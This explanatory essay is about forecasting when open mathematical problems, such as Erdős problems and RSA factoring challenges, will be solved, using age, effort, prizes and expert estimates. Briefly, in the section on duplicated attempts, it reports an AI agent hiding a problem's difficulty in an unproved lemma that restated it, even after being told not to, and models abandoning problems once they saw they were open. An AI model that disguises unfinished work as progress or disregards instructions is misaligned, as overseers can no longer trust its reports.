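The three-year check was due in late 2025, but Sempere's page still had no result in August 2026, so the rule remains untested on this list. It should be easier to tell the rule from the constant hazards with the ten-year count than with the three-year count. Even then, a single new technique that solves several conjectures at once could push the total outside the interval.

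### Which conjectures enter the data

Memory distorts every list of this kind. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the hazard look too high. But conjectures that were especially hard to solve may become more famous, which would make the hazard look too low. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve.

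A half-life of 69 or 117 years therefore describes conjectures that became famous. It is a poor guide to a question posed at the end of a recent journal article, because that question may be easy or may interest nobody.

Forgotten solutions, like those found for several Erdős problems, cause another error. A shorter, completed wait is counted as a long, censored one, so the estimated hazard is too low.

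Sempere avoids part of the memory problem by fixing the list before anyone knew which conjectures would be solved. He also suggests a quicker version, which is to count how many of the problems on Wikipedia's 2015 list have been solved since.

### When the clock starts

A problem's age depends on when it counts as posed. Lipton and Regan date P versus NP either to Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann or to Stephen Cook's precise statement in 1971. In 2026 these dates make it 70 or 55 years old, and n/(T + n) gives a 12.5% or 15% chance of a solution in the next ten years. The difference is small because both ages are large compared with ten years.

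The choice matters much more when a problem has been neglected. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular. For a problem posed in 1970 that nobody worked on until 2020, counting from 1970 gives a 15% chance of a solution in the ten years after 2026, while counting from 2020 gives 63%. The 63% is probably too high, since the rule is unreliable for young problems, but the 15% treats the 50 years of neglect as if people had spent them trying to solve the problem.

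The honeycomb conjecture was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. Very few people could have worked on it for most of those two thousand years, so its age greatly overstates the attention it received.

### When the number of solvers changes

All these formulas treat a year in 1900 as equal to a year today. One way to relax this assumption is to weight each year by the world's population, as Davidson did when he counted attempts to automate human work from 5000 BC. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as only 168 years at the average population of 1956 to 2020.

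The same adjustment works for a conjecture. Suppose the number of people working on it grows by 2% a year. The past 50 years then contain as much work as 32 years at today's level, and the next ten will contain as much as 11. Replacing T and n with these figures raises the estimate from 17% to 11/(32 + 11), or about 26%.

Steady growth in the amount of work done each year also weakens the effect of a problem's age. If work grows at 2% a year, even an infinite past adds up to only 50 years of work at today's level, so the chance of a solution within the next ten years never falls below 18%. Ord proves more generally that surviving longer still implies a longer expected future if the hazard rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially.

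These corrections use population as a stand-in for effort, but records of attempts give a better estimate where they exist. The corrections also assume that solvers change gradually, which stopped being true when AI solutions jumped in 2026.

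## Estimate from how many people have tried and how hard

These forecasts can use effort instead of calendar time. The natural unit of human effort is the person-year, or one person working full time for a year. A problem's difficulty is then the number of further person-years that gives a 50% chance of a solution. Decades in which nobody worked on the problem no longer make it seem harder. But the forecaster needs a figure for past effort, which is much harder to find than a date, and a rule for turning that figure into a forecast.

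### A forecast from effort alone

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed such a rule in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay on choosing between research projects when nobody knows their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His examples include fusion power and Goldbach's conjecture.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that every problem is solved completely when the total work on it reaches a threshold, E, and not before. Nobody knows E in advance, so the forecaster spreads probability over its possible values. The solve curve F(B) is the probability that E is at most B. He calls E itself the difficulty, whereas the difficulty defined by the solve curve is the median of E.

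The next step is to choose a prior, which describes the forecaster's beliefs before any work begins. Someone with no idea of the scale has no reason to treat the step from one person-year to two differently from the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance that a problem survives a doubling of effort should therefore be the same at every scale. The same goes for any other multiple, and only a power law meets this condition. After x person-years without success, the probability that the problem needs more than z person-years is

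(x/z)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution, and α controls how quickly the probability falls. The chance of success in the next doubling of total work is 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed. With α = 1 it is 50%, as in the rule of succession with person-years in place of years. With α = 0.15 it is 10%. The argument does not determine α, and Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems.

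Because α is hard to judge, he also offers a cruder version. The forecaster picks the smallest effort, a, that could plausibly solve the problem and the largest, b, and gives every doubling between them the same probability. This is called a log-uniform distribution, and its solve curve is

F(z) = ln(z/a)/ln(b/a).

Once x person-years have failed, the forecaster discards every value of E up to x and scales up the rest. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z becomes

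ln(z/x)/ln(b/x).

The lower limit a no longer matters. Suppose b is 100,000 person-years and mathematicians have already spent 100. The chance of success in the next doubling, which takes another 100 person-years, is ln 2/ln 1,000, or about 10%. The doubling from 200 to 400 adds another 10 percentage points but takes twice as much work. The first person-year after the initial 100 has about a 1 in 700 chance of success.

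The total chance reaches 50% at the geometric mean of x and b, which is about 3,160 person-years. Since 100 of those have already been spent, the remaining difficulty is about 3,060 person-years. The table shows how these results change with b.

| Largest plausible effort (person-years) | Chance of success in the next doubling | Further person-years for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15% | 900 |
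| 100,000 | 10% | 3,060 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 9,900 |

The upper limit is a guess. Raising it a hundredfold only halves the chance that the next doubling of effort will solve the problem, but it increases the estimated difficulty elevenfold. The model is therefore more useful for deciding whether to fund the next stage of work than for estimating the total cost.

Cotton-Barratt intends the model for problems where no tenfold range of effort holds more than about 30% of the prior probability. It fails when we know something about the limits on the effort required. If a project includes a routine task that takes 1,000 person-years, the total cannot be less than that. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 person-years, much of the probability should be near that figure.

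### Objections to the prior

The model assumes that some finite amount of effort will succeed, so it predicts eventual success even at an impossible task. One reader of the essay asked, for example, how long a person should expect to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the forecast applies only if a solution exists, and that the forecaster should multiply it by the probability that one does. If that probability is 80%, the 10% chance in the example becomes 8%. Another reader pointed out that the probability that a solution exists should fall as attempts fail. In the log-uniform model it falls slowly, and an unsuccessful doubling of effort in the example would lower it from 80% to about 78%.

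In a third comment, a reader asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt named no such set. He said he was not really defending that distribution, and referred to Fallenstein and Mennen, who had proposed it for the problem of building general-purpose AI. Adamczewski's spending curves for integer-sequence conjectures somewhat support the idea that each doubling brings equal returns, but they are of little use for estimating the threshold for any one conjecture.

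The essay raises the objection that a forecaster often knows that success is not close. Spending an extra $100 on fusion today will not produce a working reactor today, yet the Pareto distribution always allows some chance of immediate success. Cotton-Barratt accepts this but argues that it has little effect on the value of extra funding. He also agreed with a commenter that success can be partial.

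### Count the effort already spent

The most direct way to estimate past effort is to ask a specialist. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed the first 14 problems to its FrontierMath collection how many people had made serious attempts at each one. The answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Converting these counts to person-years requires another guess about how long a serious attempt lasts. If it lasts four months, a problem that three people have tried has received one person-year of work, and a problem that 75 people have tried has received 25. With b at 100,000, one more person-year has a 6% chance of solving the problem that three people have tried and a 0.5% chance of solving the one that 75 have tried.

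Specialists can count only the attempts they have heard of. A forecaster with no specialist to ask can search the literature for named attempts and partial results. For example, Erdős and Sárközy asked in 1970 how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members (problem 12 in Bloom's database). *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier papers on it, from 2001, 2004 and 2016.

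Such papers mostly record attempts that achieved something. The model needs data on attempts that achieved nothing, but these rarely produce a paper. If the literature suggests that people have done 100 person-years of work on a problem, but unpublished failures bring the true total to 300, another 100 person-years has about a 5% chance of success instead of 10%.

Citations are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because Erdős often posed several questions in one paper. Problems 652 and 654, for example, both come from a 1997 paper, according to the references in Feng and colleagues, so one cannot tell from a citation of that paper which question the citing author worked on, if any.

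Unlike unpublished failures, duplicated approaches make the total too high. If 50 mathematicians each spend a year on a problem, the recorded total is 50 person-years. But if 40 of them use a method that two people could have exhausted in the same time, only about 12 of those person-years were spent exploring anything new.

Something similar may have happened with the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured an upper limit in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians generally believed him until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians had probably spent much of their earlier effort trying to prove a false statement. If so, that effort was weak evidence of how hard a counterexample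 would be to find.

AI systems also repeat themselves. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of their agent's failures and found that it had often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. It kept doing this even when instructed not to. Repetition like this adds to the time spent on an attempt without testing many new ideas.

Other attempts are too casual to count for much. In Epoch AI's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think sometimes stopped working on a problem after identifying it as open. Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little headway on Erdős problems unless they made the problems seem easier than they were. People make casual attempts too. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the Columbia mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney spent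 an idle October evening browsing Bloom's website. Such an evening usually leaves no record unless it leads to a solution. Hundreds of them might turn up a short trick but would be unlikely to produce a new theory.

Missing records are a serious problem for AI attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many people have tried AI on Erdős problems, which problems they chose or how much they spent. Epoch AI did publish its own failures. GPT-6 Astra produced five solutions to problems from Bloom's selection of 68, and the computing cost more than $220,000 in all, including the cost of 172 attempts on problems it never solved.

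To turn a forecast in person-years into a date, the forecaster must also predict future effort. If five people work on a problem full time, the next 100 person-years will take 20 years. People may now be putting less effort into some problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he stopped trying once AI began to solve them.

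### Separate neglect from resistance

If a problem has no recorded attempts, perhaps nobody tried it, or perhaps many people failed and published nothing. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that past effort was one person-year or 100, and b is 100,000, ten more person-years have a 21% chance of success in the first case and a 1.4% chance in the second, which averages to about 11%. Almost all of that 11% comes from the possibility that the problem has been neglected. Averaging the effort first, to about 50 person-years, would wrongly give a chance of only 2.4%.

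Bloom's database contains both neglected and resistant problems. In August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open. Bloom had hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, before most of the AI work began. Some of those solutions were already years old.

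A problem's age does not reliably show how hard people have tried to solve it. Terence Tao warns, according to The Decoder, that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude, and that a problem may stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Problem 1040 dates from 1958 and the unit-distance problem, number 90, from 1946. One part of problem 1040 asks whether a certain measure of a set's size determines the smallest area that a related family of regions can have. DeepMind's agent compared two simple sets to show that it does not, and Feng and colleagues could not find that example in the literature. The unit-distance problem, by contrast, was famous in its field and already had many papers and partial results.

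### Two searches through the Erdős problems

Two teams at Google DeepMind have run AI agents on hundreds of these problems, both famous and obscure. Feng and colleagues went first, searching 700 problems in a week in December 2025. An automatic checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and rejected 137 as fundamentally flawed.

As of February 2026, the team still considered four of the 13 answers that were correct as intended to be new. The other nine problems had older solutions, of which the agent had found five in the literature and apparently worked out four itself. Two of the four new results answered only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the four would merit a research paper on its own. The team concluded that these 13 problems had been listed as open because they were obscure rather than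 difficult.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the 700 include problems that only appeared to be open. Counting only the four new results gives about 0.6%. That figure may underestimate the agent's ability, since the team did not assess the answers that the automatic checker rejected, or it may overestimate it, since more old solutions could turn up.

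In the second search, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave an agent 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and stopped work on each after 3,000 rounds without a proof. The statements were simply those that volunteers had already written in Lean, and some were separate parts or variants of the same problem. The agent resolved nine statements, and the team reported no older solutions for them. The nine belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of these unambiguously resolved. For two of the others, the agent settled only some parts or a variant, and the main problem remains open.

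The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, which leaves out the other 344 searches. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved. The real total may have been higher, because the unsuccessful searches ran to the limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense.

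These searches also left a record of the problems they failed to solve. A problem that people had ignored for decades now has at least one documented failure by a known system, which is better evidence of difficulty than the problem's age.

### Bloom's criticism of his own list

Bloom has criticised the use of his database of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. He explains in his paper with Adamczewski that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort they had already received. Many of the AI solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A rising count of solved problems may therefore mean only that the easy ones are now getting attention.

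He makes an exception for some of the AI solutions, most notably those to problems 90, 146 and 183, all famous problems that many earlier attempts had failed to solve. He selected 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős to try to identify others like them before they are solved. Most of the 68 had received a lot of attention in recent decades. According to Epoch AI, he roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by August 2026.

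However, a problem that has received attention is not necessarily hard. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of the 68 problems may have surprisingly simple solutions. Problem 74 was not hard for GPT-6 Astra, at least, which disproved it in all six attempts in Epoch AI's tests, at $47 to $271 per attempt.

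## Read prizes and bounties as evidence

A record of past attempts leaves out everyone who looked at a problem and decided not to start. Prizes provide some evidence about these people. If a sponsor has promised money for a solution and nobody has collected it, perhaps everyone who knew of the offer judged that the money wasn't worth the work.

### What an unclaimed prize implies

Let R be the prize, C the cost of an attempt and p the chance that the attempt wins. A solver who cares only about money, and does not mind risk, will try if

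pR > C.

If she knows of the offer and declines it, then

C/p ≥ R.

The left side is the cost per expected success, or what many such attempts would cost for each solution they produced.

Suppose the prize is $10,000 and a specialist values her time at $10,000 a month. She thinks three months of work would give her a 20% chance of solving the problem. Her expected winnings are $2,000 and her costs are $30,000, so she declines. Her cost per expected success is $150,000, so she would try only for a prize larger than that.

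An outsider doesn't know her 20% and sees only that she didn't try. But if no budget was worth spending, then F(B) × R can't exceed B for any budget B, which means that her solve curve lies on or below the line B/R. That line reaches 50% at half the prize, so

D ≥ R/2.

The difficulty for this specialist is therefore at least $5,000, or two weeks of her time. This bound is correct but weak, since she has only a 20% chance of solving the problem after three months. At the same rate of pay, an unclaimed $500 prize implies a difficulty of at least half a day, and an unclaimed $1 million prize about four years.

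Even these limits hold only if solvers declined to try, and an unclaimed prize doesn't prove that they did. If five people each make a worthwhile attempt with a 20% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that all five fail. Competition causes a different error, because p is the chance of winning, not of finding a solution. If ten equally good teams compete, each has about a 10% chance of winning even if all of them could solve the problem, so all ten may stay away from an easy problem if an attempt costs more than a tenth of the prize.

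The solver's p is also only an opinion. Erdős offered a small cash prize for a proof or disproof of his unit-distance conjecture, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*. The conjecture was false, so anyone who tried to prove it had overestimated p.

### Why the advertised amount is a poor measure of the reward

Money is usually a small part of what a mathematician gains by solving a famous problem. If V is the value of recognition, job offers and satisfaction, the condition for trying becomes p(R + V) > C, and the lower limit on difficulty rises to (R + V)/2. If the prize is $500 and the recognition is worth $200,000, the prize list omits almost all of the reward. For an AI company, V also includes publicity. Quanta Magazine says the Erdős problems have become a series of public-relations coups for technology companies.

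Many prizes were meant as tokens, not payment. Erdős continued a custom among mathematicians of offering a bottle of wine or a good meal for the solution to a new problem (Quanta Magazine, 2017). A token prize is evidence that the sponsor wanted an answer, but it is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

Inflation reduces the value of a prize that nobody updates. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since Erdős died in 1996, so a $500 prize now buys less than $250 would have bought then. Refusals from the years when the prize was worth most are the strongest evidence. A forecaster should convert the amount into current money before comparing it with current wages or computing costs.

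The inequality also doesn't apply to people who never heard of the offer. Erdős wrote over 1,000 papers, and nobody had collected all the problems in them before Bloom began his website in 2023. Only a few dozen readers may have known about a prize mentioned once in conference proceedings. Claiming the money also takes some effort. The foundation that now honours Erdős's offers pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution and the winner has documented that Erdős offered that amount.

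### Erdős's amounts as a forecast

Erdős chose the amount of each prize himself, so it can be read as his opinion of the problem, whether or not anyone responded to the offer. His prizes ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars. He offered more for problems he thought important or difficult, and Adamczewski and Bloom treat the amount as reflecting either or both. An easy but important problem could therefore carry the same prize as a hard but less important one.

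Erdős sometimes stated his judgement of difficulty explicitly. The sunflower conjecture concerns collections of sets in which every pair overlaps in exactly the same elements. He offered $1,000 for settling just the case of three such sets, which he expected to contain "the whole difficulty". His other amounts are harder to interpret because he was not always consistent, and where the records disagree Bloom lists the highest figure. Bloom gives $5,000 for problem 3, on evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, and $500 for problem 1, but Erdős did not necessarily think problem 3 was ten times as hard.

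Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set could have a largest member smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra found that the largest member can be smaller by any factor.

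The table gives the machine cost of this solution and the other four from FrontierMath Erdős. The last column includes the cost of failed attempts where it is known. Each figure in that column is the prize that would have covered the computing or, if some costs are unknown, a lower limit on that prize.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
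| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | more than $890 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | $159 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | $211 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | more than $900 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | more than $1,100 |

The $500 offered for problem 1 would have covered the cost of one of its two solutions, but not the average cost. The same amount would have easily covered problems 74 and 126, but not 548 or 571. Bloom considers the proof for 571 the most difficult of the five, which is consistent with its place at the top of the last column.

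The $500 prize is close to the machine cost of problem 1 only by coincidence. Erdős knew nothing about the price of computing in 2026, and mathematicians had been publishing partial results on the problem since the 1950s, work that cost far more than $500 in salaries.

The table also makes prizes look more adequate than they were, because nobody knew beforehand which five problems would be solved. In the main benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra had a 3% success rate at $300 per problem. At that rate, a $500 prize for a problem chosen at random from the collection would have been worth $15 per attempt. The expected cost per success was $10,000, more than Erdős offered for most problems, so the prize money alone would not have justified starting these searches.

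### One price for seven problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. The amounts are equal, so they don't show which problems are harder, and the institute did not present them as estimates of difficulty. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. P versus NP carries the same prize and is still open 26 years after the offer.

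Partial results would have been better evidence than the prize of how the Poincaré conjecture and P versus NP differed in difficulty. Richard Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow, the method that Perelman completed, in 1982, and had proposed a programme for using it to prove the Poincaré conjecture. P versus NP had no comparable programme that specialists expected to resolve it.

Perelman declined the million dollars when the institute awarded it in 2010, so C, p and R alone can't explain his decision to work on the problem. For people who want the money, the inequality puts the difficulty of an unsolved Clay problem at at least $500,000, or the four years of a specialist's time calculated above. Mathematicians have spent far longer than that on P versus NP, so the prize doesn't raise the lower limit that their failed attempts already imply.

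### When an algorithm predicts the cost

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company behind it published the RSA Factoring Challenge, a list of such products of increasing size. It offered cash prizes of up to $200,000 for factoring them, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The company ended the challenge in 2007, when most of the larger numbers were still unfactored.

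These problems differ from conjectures because a method that solves them is already known. The general number field sieve first collects billions of numerical relations, a step called sieving, and then solves an enormous system of equations to combine them into the factors. For a number N, the work grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

The formula leaves out factors that change slowly with N, so it is most reliable for comparing numbers of similar size. Schneier on Security's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019) puts the work of factoring RSA-240 at about 900 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The formula predicts 2.7 times as much work for RSA-250. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports an actual figure of 2,700 core-years, or three times as much.

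Two larger numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, were factored in September 2026. RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits, but RSA-896 is named for its 896 binary digits and has 270 decimal digits.

| Number | Predicted work (RSA-250 = 1) | Actual computing |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 0.37 | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 1 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 2.6 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 6.7 | about 30 GPU-years |

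Starting from the 2020 record, the formula predicts about 7,000 core-years for RSA-260. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition instead ran the sieve on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, and AI coding agents helped adapt and tune the software. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, gives Lu's estimate of the computing cost as $414,000. Lu used an existing algorithm but estimated that his sieving cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best publicly known methods. Sieving took 77% of the GPU time, so at ten times the price the total would have been roughly $3.3 million. A budget based on the older methods would therefore have been about eight times too high.

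Sixteen days later, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with Claude on idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two primes published in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Scaling up from Lu's run gives a forecast of 35 GPU-years. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The forecast was only 17% too high, although the two runs may have used different GPUs.

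At Lu's price per GPU-day, RSA-896 would have cost about $920,000. The challenge had offered $75,000 for it, which implies a difficulty of at least $37,500. That lower limit was correct but only one twenty-fifth of the cost in 2026, after 19 years of improvement in computers. Neither Lu nor Weis could collect a prize, so they must have had other reasons for the work. Both used spare computing capacity, which made their extra costs much lower than the market price.

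The prizes were an even worse guide to relative difficulty. RSA-2048 carried the top prize of $200,000, 2.7 times the prize for RSA-896. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the sieve's growth formula to estimate that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The estimate is rough over so wide a gap, but no plausible correction would bring it near 2.7.

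The formula is more useful for numbers closer in size to the record. A 1,024-bit number should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. With 2,048 GPUs, the most Weis used, that would take a little over five months. This fits his conclusion, reported in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), that many organisations with data-centre computing could now break 1,024-bit keys.

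All these forecasts are upper limits on difficulty, because someone may find a faster algorithm. Most open problems in mathematics have no such limit, since nobody knows a method that is certain to work.

### What a prize adds to age and attempts

Suppose mathematicians have already spent 100 person-years on a problem without solving it. At $120,000 a year, that is $12 million worth of work. A $1 million prize, with its lower limit of $500,000, would not change the estimate. A prize adds information only if it is large compared with the effort already recorded, which is rare in mathematics. Prices for undiscovered software flaws can be more informative, because buyers pay for many of them and sellers work for the money.

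When the number of attempts is unknown, a prize can help estimate it, since prizes attract attention. In the earlier case, past effort was equally likely to be one person-year or 100, and ten more person-years had about an 11% chance of success. If the problem has a well-publicised prize, and such prizes are three times as common among heavily studied problems as among neglected ones, the odds of heavy study rise to three to one and the chance of success falls to about 6%. If a specialist then confirms that past effort was close to 100 person-years, the chance is 1.4% with or without the prize. Lowering it again because the prize is unclaimed would count the same failures twice.

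The date of the offer can also improve a difficulty estimate based on a problem's age, because it may show when people began working on it after a period of neglect.

The amount of a prize is most useful as a knowledgeable sponsor's opinion of how hard the problem is. It is best compared with others the same sponsor set at about the same time, which removes most of the effect of inflation and differences in wealth. Even then, a larger prize may mean only that the sponsor cared more about the answer.

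## Ask experts, and check how good their guesses are

A prize reflects its sponsor's opinion of a problem, but that opinion can mix difficulty with importance. A forecaster who can reach specialists can ask them about difficulty alone. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and the forecaster can judge how far to trust them only from a record of earlier answers.

### Ask questions that time can answer

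If an expert says only that a problem is "very hard", nobody can check later whether that was right. A usable question specifies the solver, the budget, the deadline and what counts as a solution, such as "What is the probability that one specialist in this subfield, working full time from today's literature, will have a proof that other specialists accept within five years?" Asking for the same probability at one, five and twenty years gives three points on the solve curve, and the forecaster can check the first after a year.

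The forecaster should also ask whether the expert's answer assumes that a solution exists. Suppose a mathematician gives a specialist a 50% chance of solving a problem within three months on that assumption, and thinks the problem is 80% likely to be solvable. The overall chance is then 40%. With a constant hazard rate, the overall chance reaches 50% after about 4.2 months.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described a well-specified bet with Tamay Besiroglu in an interview with Epoch AI. Litt gave 3-to-1 odds that no AI system would be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by early 2030. The system must write them autonomously and repeatedly, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The odds imply a 25% chance that Besiroglu wins. Litt now thinks the bet is a poor proxy for the question they cared about, whether AI will surpass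 humans at mathematical research in general.

If there are several experts, each should answer in writing before they discuss the problem. Otherwise the first to speak may pull the others towards the same number, and five answers will contain little more information than one. A simple average is a reasonable way to combine probabilities, but the geometric mean or the median is safer for times. If three experts say two months, six months and five years, the ordinary mean is 23 months, the geometric mean is nine months and the median is six months.

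The usual way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²,

where n is the number of forecasts, p is each forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives invented five-year forecasts for five problems.

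| Problem | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Solved in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% | yes |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% | yes |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 20% | no |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 25% | no |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | no |
| Brier score | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.105 | |

Expert A's score is (0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1²)/5. The averaged forecast scores better than either expert because they made their largest errors on different problems. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the mean of the two experts' scores, which is 0.127 here, but it does not always score better than the better expert.

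Five problems are too few to show which expert is better. If problem 2 had stayed open, A would have scored 0.062 and B 0.192. A low score can also mean little when solutions are rare. On a list where 3% of the problems are solved, someone who guesses 0% every time scores 0.03. It is therefore best to compare the experts' scores with the score of a simple rule, such as a constant hazard rate, on the same problems.

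### How Epoch AI asked

Epoch AI asked each contributor to its collection of open problems how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. The answers for the first 14 problems ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range still gives at least a little information.

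But noise could also produce a large range. Each contributor rated their own problem, so the range may reflect differences between optimistic and pessimistic mathematicians instead of differences between problems. To find out, Epoch AI could ask several mathematicians to rate the same problems independently. If the correlation between any two raters is r, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters is

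kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If the guesses of two individual experts correlate at r = 0.3, the average guesses of two groups of five would correlate at 0.68. If r = 0, larger groups would not increase agreement. Even high agreement would not prove that the guesses were accurate, because mathematicians in the same field may share a mistaken belief.

The contributors also rated how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI defines four tiers.

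| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were at this level. Few people outside the subfield would pay attention. |
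| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take notice and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. It could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

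### Ratings revised after a solution

The first problem that Epoch AI counted as solved by AI was later removed from the collection. It concerned hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with groups of those points. A hypergraph contains a partition of size n if one can choose n points and some of the groups so that each chosen point lies in exactly one chosen group. The task was to build hypergraphs that contain no partition above a given size and have more points than the best known construction by a constant factor.

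Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives ratings from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who had posed the problem with Paul Larson in 2019 and had tried several times to solve it. He thought that 5–10 mathematicians had made serious attempts, that an expert would need one to three months, and that the problem was 95–99% likely to be solvable. He rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to appear in a standard specialist journal.

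Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian called it exciting and planned to publish it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* points out that this matched the rating he had given the problem in advance. He had wondered whether the solution's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. In later tests with four attempts per model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, never did.

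These results confirm that the problem was solvable, but they do not test Brian's guess that a human expert would take one to three months. The human solving time is censored, because nobody can now observe how long an expert would have taken without the AI solution.

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum standard of notability. The published definition of the lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, so a problem from 2019 would have failed even if nobody had solved it. Epoch AI did not say whether the problem's age was the reason. In March it had removed another problem that also had an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

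Reviewing a problem's difficulty rating only after it is solved can distort an AI system's record. Suppose ten of 50 problems are rated too high, and the system solves five of those ten and no others. If the organisers re-examine only solved problems, they will remove those five and keep the five overrated problems that remain unsolved, so the system's record falls from five solutions to none. A fairer method is to keep the original ratings and have new raters judge all the problems together, without knowing which have been solved.

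Estimates of difficulty also change once a problem is solved. In his textbook series *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth grades exercises from 0 to 50. A 10 should take about a minute, a 20 about a quarter of an hour, and a 40 may be enough for a term project. A 50 is a research problem that was unsolved as far as Knuth knew. He gave Fermat's Last Theorem a 50 in early editions and lowered it to 45 after Andrew Wiles proved it, so a 50 marks a problem as open rather than measuring its difficulty.

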